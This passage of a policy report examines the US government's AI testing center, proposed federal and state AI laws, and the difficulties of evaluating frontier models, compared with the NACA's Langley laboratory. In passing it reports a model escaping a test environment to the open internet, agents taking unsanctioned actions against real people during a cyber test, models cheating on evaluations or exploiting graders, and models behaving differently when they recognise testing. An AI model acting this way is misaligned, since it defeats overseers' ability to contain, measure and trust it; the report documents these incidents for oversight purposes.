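Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would change this. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, H.R. 9363, a week later. As drafted for introduction, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would establish the Center in NIST by law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Center would evaluate frontier models from the United States and from foreign adversaries for dangers to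 national and economic security, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Under the bill, the director would set up a process for developers to sign voluntary testing agreements, and would have no power to make rules or enforce anything. Under Obernolte's draft, the Center could not publish information that developers handed over unless they consented, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate them. The director could publish the Center's evaluations, but the draft does not explain how that would work when an evaluation depends on a company's confidential information. The NACA, by contrast, kept the right to publish the tests it did for companies.

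The draft would also let the Center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay scales, at up to the Vice President's salary. The whole arrangement would end after five years.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million, much nearer to the £66 million a year that UK AISI receives, and another to remove the cap on experts. He withdrew both, explaining that nobody yet knew how much the Center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but worried about the bill's chances.

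The small sum might help the bill pass, as a small sum helped the NACA's founding act in 1915, but Obernolte argued that the Center would have too many duties for $20 million.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's second bill goes much further. In early June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad AI law that would override some state laws, Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Under the draft, developers would have reported accidents to the Center, which would also have licensed private auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill with four co-sponsors, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). It would give those jobs to a new official,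 the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: help with a weapon in a way that public sources would not, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

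Duties increase with a developer's size. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), sets them out as follows.

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks no later than its release, and report serious safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year.
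- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", a private body that checks continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

Protection counts as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement, since both are guesses about the future. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and could lose their licences if models they approved proved inadequately protected.

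A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. Obernolte's first bill would deny the Center regulatory powers like these. But under this proposal, private firms hired by the developers would do the checking. The summary mentions no role for the Center in that work and no budget for the new office.

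Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But as of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress was still working out its approach in October, when Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Two other bills, S. 3952 in the Senate and H.R. 8516 in the House, also have parts about the Center.

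### Must developers submit their models for testing?

No federal statute appears to require a developer to give the government a model to test. The bill that the Science Committee approved would keep testing voluntary. At the end of September 2026, Trump announced that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. He had signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity around the beginning of June. Such an order can direct federal agencies to offer tests, but a President generally needs a statute to compel a private company to take part.

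Three states have gone further than Congress, mainly by requiring developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

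Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditors may well want to see test results, but they will be private, and the state will have no laboratory of its own.

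The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, a provision its sponsors aimed at laws like these three. New York had opened developer registration by November, so it evidently expected to enforce its law on schedule.

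## How close is the US government's AI testing center to being a laboratory?

The Center is a testing laboratory in the basic sense that its own technical staff measure what AI models can do. It has much less control than Langley had over its money, its leadership and what it publishes.

The Commerce Department launched the center in 2023 inside its standards agency, NIST. Its job was research and testing from the start, whereas the laboratory at Langley grew out of an advisory committee. In 1913, Samuel Stratton reportedly wanted the aeronautical laboratory for the Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, but did not get it.

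### Two changes of name

The center was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. Under President Joe Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also tested a model jointly with UK AISI before its release.

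In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. A NIST presentation (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. Lutnick also directed CAISI to focus more on national security and foreign models, according to a study of the center's budget by IFP, a Washington think tank.

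The Center's work seems to have changed less than its name, which dropped the word "safety". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026, cites two people familiar with the Center who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden.

The Center became CAISSI around the end of September 2026, in a second renaming that changed only the vocabulary. Trump had ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The Center's mission page still has the 2025 sentence about industry's point of contact, with "SI" in place of "AI".

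According to that NIST page, the Center also negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It checks foreign models for backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. It represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Langley's engineers had no comparable duty to defend the companies whose designs they tested.

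### What the agreements with developers provide

The Center has agreements with at least five developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Center can evaluate models before and after public release, and its staff can test them in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

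Developers also often send versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. A frontier model normally refuses some requests, such as one for help breaking into a bank's computers. With only the normal version, testers would learn how often it refused, but not how much it could help an attacker who got around the refusals.

These terms give the Center something outside researchers mostly lack. But developers take part voluntarily, and Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on the Center's findings.

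Later in May the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the three new deals from its website without explanation. The old link now led to the Center's own site, which The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* took as a sign that the testing was probably continuing. The article also reported that several federal officials had questioned whether the government should have early access to the models at all, since foreign spies might try to steal them from it.

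### What the Center has tested

By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its NIST news page lists only about half a dozen, and nearly all of those cover Chinese models that anyone can download.

The Center's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered several from DeepSeek. The Center reported shortcomings and risks, including serious security weaknesses. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, later cited the work as a way for American businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese products.

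In April 2026 the Center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Center ranked it against other models by combining the results of nine widely used public tests with those of its own test, PortBench. The public tests covered computer security, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

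Anyone can run the nine public tests, and a model may have seen some of their questions during training, so PortBench was the Center's most distinctive contribution to that evaluation. Because other laboratories could have done most of the evaluation, it was more like the work of Langley's first wind tunnel than that of its later ones.

In July 2026 the Center and UK AISI tested the cyberattack abilities and safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop attack software or carry out offensive operations. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted that finding in a letter to Lutnick and added that in August the same model had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. The escape was a separate incident, but it suggests that the two institutes' concern was justified.

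IFP explains that a model's results on such tests depend partly on the software that testers put around it, so they have to try several set-ups to find out what it can really do. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. The Center's research blog has covered how models cheat on tests.

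The Center also does more general research. By early December it had published recommended practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and was taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. These documents resemble Langley's airfoil reports more than the DeepSeek evaluations do, because other testers can apply them to models the Center has never tested.

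### Money, staff and computing power

The Center receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. Transformer and IFP put its funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. Their figure includes half of a $10 million loan, which the Center could spend over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported the loan when the fund approved it for the Safety Institute. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, which may be why the Associated Press figure is lower.

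Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the Center's, and AP puts it at about eight times. They use the same British budget but different figures for the Center's funding.

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the Center for fiscal 2027, including $16 million for faster testing of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones. IFP estimates that a basic version of the Center would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in Trump's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. IFP advocates a bigger Center, but it based its estimates partly on interviews with evaluation organisations and on staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support.

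NIST does not appear to publish the Center's staff numbers. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times the Center's staff. That suggests the Center has about 30 people. IFP's cost figures suggest a similar number. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them and nothing else.

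The staff's skill may make up for some of the shortage. The Center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. The Center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend.

Computing power is harder to judge, because the Center has no widely reported figure like Britain's £1.5 billion of shared supercomputers. IFP budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or roughly $6 million of the $84 million. At the Center's present size, the same share would be well under $1 million. The Center's duties include working with the Energy Department, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but the Center has no claim on those machines.

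### Leadership, secrecy and the White House in 2026

In April 2026 the Center had two directors within a few days, first Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then Chris Fall. According to Khanna's letter, Burns was removed four days into the job. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It said it chose Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Neither account suggests that Burns had done the job badly.

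Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the Center's acting director, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop. The Center still had no permanent director when AP reported on it in November.

Between the two departures, Trump changed who would judge the most capable models. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well models carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order asks participating developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the companies that get it early.

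The NSA's director helps set the standard and makes the final decision about which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work under government contract and do not depend on developers' money, should check the assessments. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help people do the same. But under the order, an intelligence agency makes the most sensitive judgements, while the Center's own mission covers unclassified evaluations.

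A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. Questions from Congress had begun by 26 June, though AP dates them to August. That day, Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with the Center.

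Khanna's letter of 13 August was more hostile. He asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the changes of director and the deleted web page. He also complained that the Center had stopped reporting whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although under the AI Action Plan it was supposed to publish such findings where appropriate.

AP's report that the Center "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong. NIST's news page shows that the Center has released assessments of three Chinese models since the pause began, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The page appears to list no evaluation of an American model since the joint test with UK AISI, when the Center still had its first name. The Center was therefore publishing little about American models even before the pause, and the public learns much more from it about Chinese ones.

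The White House finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models at the start of August, as the order required. It did not release the document, the measurements or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Companies that were not briefed had little basis for deciding whether to join.

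The voluntary pact at the end of September left a similar gap, because by November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were policing themselves. The Center would be an obvious choice to do the checking.

By then the White House was taking more control of the Center. Around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. That may be why Budd addressed his letter to them. In October the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce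 Department. AP's sources described only an informal reporting arrangement. Both accounts rest on anonymous officials, but they agree that White House control was increasing.

Critics feared that the Center's findings would be muted, and told AP that the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Months earlier, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. No published evidence shows that anyone has altered any of the testing center's results, but the changes of director and the pause in reports show that officials above it can decide who runs it and what it publishes.

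People who hoped that closeness to Trump would help the Center were right that it needed more influence. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the Center had apparently tested one of them days earlier. Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to the President.

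Transformer also noticed that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none by the Center. That is weaker evidence, because the Center may have found problems that it could not make public.

### How does it compare with Langley?

The NACA dedicated Langley five years after Congress created the committee, and the Center is now three years old. The NACA figures below are from Roland's history.

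| | The NACA and Langley, 1915 to 1920 | The Center, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $5,000 in fiscal 1915, $205,000 in 1919, $175,000 in 1920 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Facilities | Three buildings on army land, including a wind tunnel | Its own tests, run on models that developers supply or anyone can download |
| Publication | The committee decided | The White House can order a pause |
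| Legal basis | An act of Congress, and independent status from 1917 | Decisions by Commerce Secretaries |
| Leadership | Members appointed by the President, who elected an Executive Committee | Three directors since April 2026, counting the acting one |

The Center has more money than the NACA had in 1919, when the NACA's $205,000, worth roughly $4 million today, had to cover construction as well as research. But the NACA's funding had grown about fortyfold in four years. The Center was still receiving $10 million in November 2026, a month into the fiscal year for which the administration had requested $27 million.

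Langley's buildings also gave it some protection, because Congress did not want to waste the money spent on them. The Center has less that Congress would be reluctant to abandon. Its most valuable assets are skilled people, whom developers can hire away for more money, and access to models, which developers could withdraw.

At the NACA, George Lewis also held results back sometimes, but he was part of the agency and was mostly protecting its reputation for accuracy. The order to the Center came from outside and covered reports regardless of their quality.

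Reporting to the White House would not by itself make the Center less independent than the NACA, which also reported to the President. But the NACA had a founding act, and from fiscal 1919 Congress funded it through a separate law, so a President who disliked its findings could not simply reorganise it. Its history also gives little reason to expect that closeness to the President brings money. Woodrow Wilson thought the first request for a laboratory was a great mistake, and the NACA's most reliable supporters were the congressional committees that handled the navy's budget.

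## What would an AI testing laboratory need that Langley did not?

An AI testing laboratory would need much less construction than Langley did, but much more cooperation from the companies whose products it tested. Once Congress had paid for a wind tunnel, Langley's engineers could use it for years to test scale models of any wing they chose. An AI laboratory would spend most of its money on staff and computing, and would still have to ask developers for the models it wanted to test.

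### Access to the models

Developers decide how much of a model outside testers can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers. With grey-box access, they also see some of its inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and may be able to train it further on their own examples. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity, its training data and the developer's design documents.

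Black-box tests can reveal that a model does something dangerous, but testers may be wrong about why. White-box access probably gives the most accurate picture of the risk. It also gives thieves and foreign spies more ways to steal the model or tamper with it, which is why developers hold back. Nobody has settled how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access" without defining it. Hurel and colleagues wrote about private evaluators after consulting 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, in a project that Google funded. A government laboratory would have to negotiate the same questions of access and security.

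Langley's engineers routinely had the equivalent of white-box access. When an engine overheated under one of Fred Weick's cowlings, his team reshaped the metal and measured again. A tester with black-box access to an AI model is more like someone who can only ask the pilot to try certain manoeuvres and watch from the ground.

### Computing power

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers limit how many it may use on a task. This limit can have a large effect on the score. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models in UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* could manage cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, and with 50 million they could manage tasks of about 14 hours. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

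A single test run is cheap. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, at the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, running 78 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,800 per model.

The hardest tasks are difficult to test because they can use so many tokens. Work that would take a person a week can use billions. In the institute's tests, each doubling of the token limit added about the same amount to the success rate. So if raising the limit from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five percentage points, the next five points require a limit of 40 million, and the five after that require 80 million.

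Langley also had trouble with power, but its engineers could calculate when they had reached realistic conditions. AI testers can only raise the resource limit until the score stops rising, and on the hardest tasks the score is often still rising when the money runs out. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest limit that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

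### Secure facilities and staff

An AI testing laboratory has to protect its models from theft and keep them contained during tests. In a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic and shut everything down within about an hour of discovering the actions. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. It has since begun adding that monitoring and tightening its controls on internet access.

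A laboratory testing AI agents would need to contain them, which means guessing what they might try, and the next model may try something else. Langley's nearest equivalent was the steel tank that held the compressed air in its variable-density tunnel, and engineers could calculate how thick the steel needed to be.

Staff are probably the hardest thing to afford. OpenAI's stock awards average $1.5 million per worker (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Most of UK AISI's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of about 29%. Employing 100 people at the top of that range would cost about £19 million including pensions, under a third of the institute's £66 million budget. Matching OpenAI's average stock award for the same 100 people would cost $150 million, far more than the whole budget.

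The AI Security Institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, according to the institute. So some people will accept less money to work there, perhaps because they think the work matters or because they can test models from several companies. Engineers who left Langley for manufacturers took its methods to firms that needed them, but a tester who leaves for an AI developer takes knowledge of how the government tests that developer's models.

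### One evaluation from start to finish

Finally, a laboratory needs test methods, and in AI these become outdated quickly. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Those tasks test single skills, such as finding one flaw in one program, so the institute had also built longer ones. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute used them to test the same model in April 2026.

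The testers began the evaluation by asking whether a model that already had a way into a company's network could take over the whole network without human help. This question is narrower than whether the model is dangerous, and the testers could build a test to answer it.

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. Each step counts towards a score, so testers learn something even from a model that fails halfway. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

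The testers then equipped the model as an attacker would, with instructions to attack, network access and 100 million tokens per attempt. Testers call this work elicitation, and doing it carelessly makes a model look weaker than it is. For earlier cybersecurity tests, the institute had also added a tool that condensed the record of a long task so that the model could keep track of what it had tried.

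The testers let the model attack the company network ten times, because a model can take a different route each time. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute estimated that people would need about 20 hours to carry out the attack, but the post does not mention timing any experts on the network. In its chemistry and biology tests, the institute compares models with PhD-level experts, which gives a firmer baseline but costs more.

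The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulation had no security staff responding to attacks and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary part of that network, so the institute learned little from this about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

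*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting test results in which evaluators state the threat they had in mind, how the score relates to real-world consequences, and which conditions the test left out. The institute's post covers the first and last well. But it does not estimate how many companies are as weakly defended as the simulated one, and nobody can work out how much damage the model might do without that number.

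### How much can ten attempts prove?

Three successes in ten attempts is a success rate of 30%, but the model's true rate could be quite different. Statisticians measure the likely error with a formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the success rate and n the number of attempts. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 0.145. As a rule of thumb, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured one, or between about 1% and 59%. This rule is crude for so few attempts, so the ranges below come from an exact calculation, which assumes that the attempts are independent.

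| Attempts | Successes | True success rates that fit the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 40% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% |

If the model's true success rate were below 7%, testers would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of seeing three or more successes in ten attempts. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many attempts. At the prices the institute reported for shorter runs, 100 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost up to $12,000, though newer models may cost more to run.

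The same arithmetic matters when testers compare two models. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported that it completed the company network in six attempts out of ten, compared with three for the earlier version. If both versions had really succeeded 45% of the time, their results would still have differed by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons, so these results alone would have been weak evidence that the newer version was better. It probably was better, because it also completed Cooling Tower in three attempts out of ten, and no model had completed that network before.

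The institute has acknowledged in its work on token limits that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely. It has since released a free tool that repeats a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is clear, so that testers use their computing power where it helps most.

### Why a score does not predict harm

Langley's wind tunnels were useful because a physical law connected a small wing in the tunnel to a large one in flight. If the Reynolds numbers matched, the air flowed in the same pattern. No comparable law connects an evaluation score to the harm a model will do in use. An AI laboratory with enough money could reduce sampling error as far as it liked, but it would still lack such a law.

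Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is not a direct measurement of ability. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, an evaluator who concludes that it has mastered 80% of the subject is assuming, among other things, that the questions represent the subject fairly and that wrong answers come from ignorance rather than, say, confusion about the wording. Psychologists who design tests for people normally state such assumptions. Jo and Wilson show that changing them can change a model's reported performance a good deal.

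The nearest thing to a scaling law is a pattern that UK AISI found across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens a model needs is roughly proportional to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If a task takes a person twice as long, the model needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. This helps testers choose a token budget. But the pattern is a line fitted to scattered data from two fields, it may shift as models improve, and it relates effort to the length of a task, not to harm.

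Langley could also check its predictions by flying the aircraft. After the tunnel tests of the cowling, its pilots flew a Curtiss Hawk fitted with one and measured the change in speed. An AI laboratory can't check a prediction about cyberattacks or biological weapons by letting an attack happen. The harm also depends on what attackers want and how well their targets defend themselves, not only on the model.

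Researchers who study evaluations say a test has internal validity if the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if that ability carries over to real use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports many failures of both kinds. Some agents' scores were too high because they found the answer directly or exploited the program that marked their work. Others could score well while breaking rules, such as a requirement to ask the user for confirmation, which a test that checks only the final answer would miss. The paper's proposed remedy is to read the full record of what an agent did. UK AISI found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations.

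Ensuring that test results hold in real use, known as external validity, is at least as hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that wrote working code, but people could not use it in a real project without significant extra work on its documentation, formatting and quality. Scores can also be too high because a model memorised the answers in training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most assessments test one model in isolation, and that few include a representative number of human participants. This is a serious gap because many of the dangers governments worry about involve a person using a model. Recent models also often recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

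Memorised answers, shortcuts and missing defenders make a model look more capable than it is, while low token limits and poor elicitation make it look less capable. Because these errors work in opposite directions, nobody can simply apply a correction, as Langley's engineers learned to do for small aircraft models. A government can still learn a lot from the tests. If a model cannot attack an undefended network after a thorough attempt at elicitation, it is unlikely to manage an attack on a defended one. If models suddenly start to succeed on undefended networks, defenders have reason to prepare.

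### Keeping up with new models

Langley could work slowly because its results still applied to the aircraft that manufacturers were building when the results came out. Almost three years passed between the question about cowlings at its 1926 conference and the record flight of the Lockheed Air Express, and Langley's study of air pressure on aircraft in hard manoeuvres lasted eight years.

AI testers have months at best. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, and Mythos 5.1 came out in early September. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated company network, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so about a month later, each in three attempts out of ten. The institute has estimated that, from late 2024, the length of cybersecurity task a leading model can finish doubled every 4.7 months at the 2.5 million token limit, and faster at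 higher limits. If that pace held for as long as the cowling work took, a laboratory that started with models capable of one-hour tasks would finish with models capable of tasks longer than 100 hours.

UK AISI found that newer models did worse than the ones before them on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A laboratory therefore has to rerun all its tests for each model, and sometimes for each version of a model. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the government would get a covered model at most 30 days before the developer's trusted partners, so the tests would have to be ready before the model arrived.

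A laboratory can reuse the software that runs its tests, but the tasks themselves become outdated quickly. The institute expects that simulated networks without defenders will soon be so easy that results on them won't distinguish the best models, and it plans to build networks with defenders.

### What a government brings to the work

Developers have better access to their own models than any outsider does, and they have more computing power and better-paid staff. These advantages could be a reason to leave testing to them, but a government has other advantages.

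One need is access to classified knowledge. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that state-backed evaluators could bring national security information into their tests. It had an interest in saying so, since it is a state-backed evaluator itself, but the point is sound. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ. The Federation of American Scientists notes that research centres in the United States, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. But outside scientists can't check classified tests, just as they can't check the NSA's assessments.

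A government can also compare rival developers' models. UK AISI has run models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same simulated network. In July 2026, UK AISI and the Center found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cybersecurity. A developer could run the same test on its competitors' public models, but it normally could not get their unreleased models or switch off their filters. Its customers would also have reason to doubt a comparison that ranked its own model first.

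Independence would be harder for an AI testing laboratory to claim than it was for Langley. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh point out that credible crash-test results depend on independent evaluation, and that drug companies cannot certify their own new drugs as safe. UK AISI and the Center have both tested models, so Garcia and Siegel Singh go too far when they write that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on developers and the testers that developers choose. They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They therefore propose that private auditors do the testing and that a federal clearinghouse accredit the auditors and assign them to developers.

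A government does not have to build a frontier model to test one. The NACA did not manufacture aircraft, but it discovered things about them that their manufacturers did not know. UK AISI found weaknesses in the leading models on a budget smaller than OpenAI's stock awards for 100 people. A government does need some staff who have worked where such models are made, because eliciting a model's full abilities depends on knowing how it behaves and what might be holding it back.

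## Could AI developers capture the body that advises on or tests their models?

AI developers could capture a body that advises on or tests their models, because they control much of what it needs: the models, information about how they work, and people who know how to test them. Researchers have documented a lot of industry influence on AI policy, but they have not shown that developers have captured NAIAC, the Center or UK AISI. Scholars disagree about how much evidence it would take to show capture.

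### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler thought an industry wants up to four things from government: money, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing.

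One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He compared 48 states and found that the limits were looser where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, where many farmers owned trucks, and where the roads were good. He concluded that the rules followed the interests of the groups concerned.

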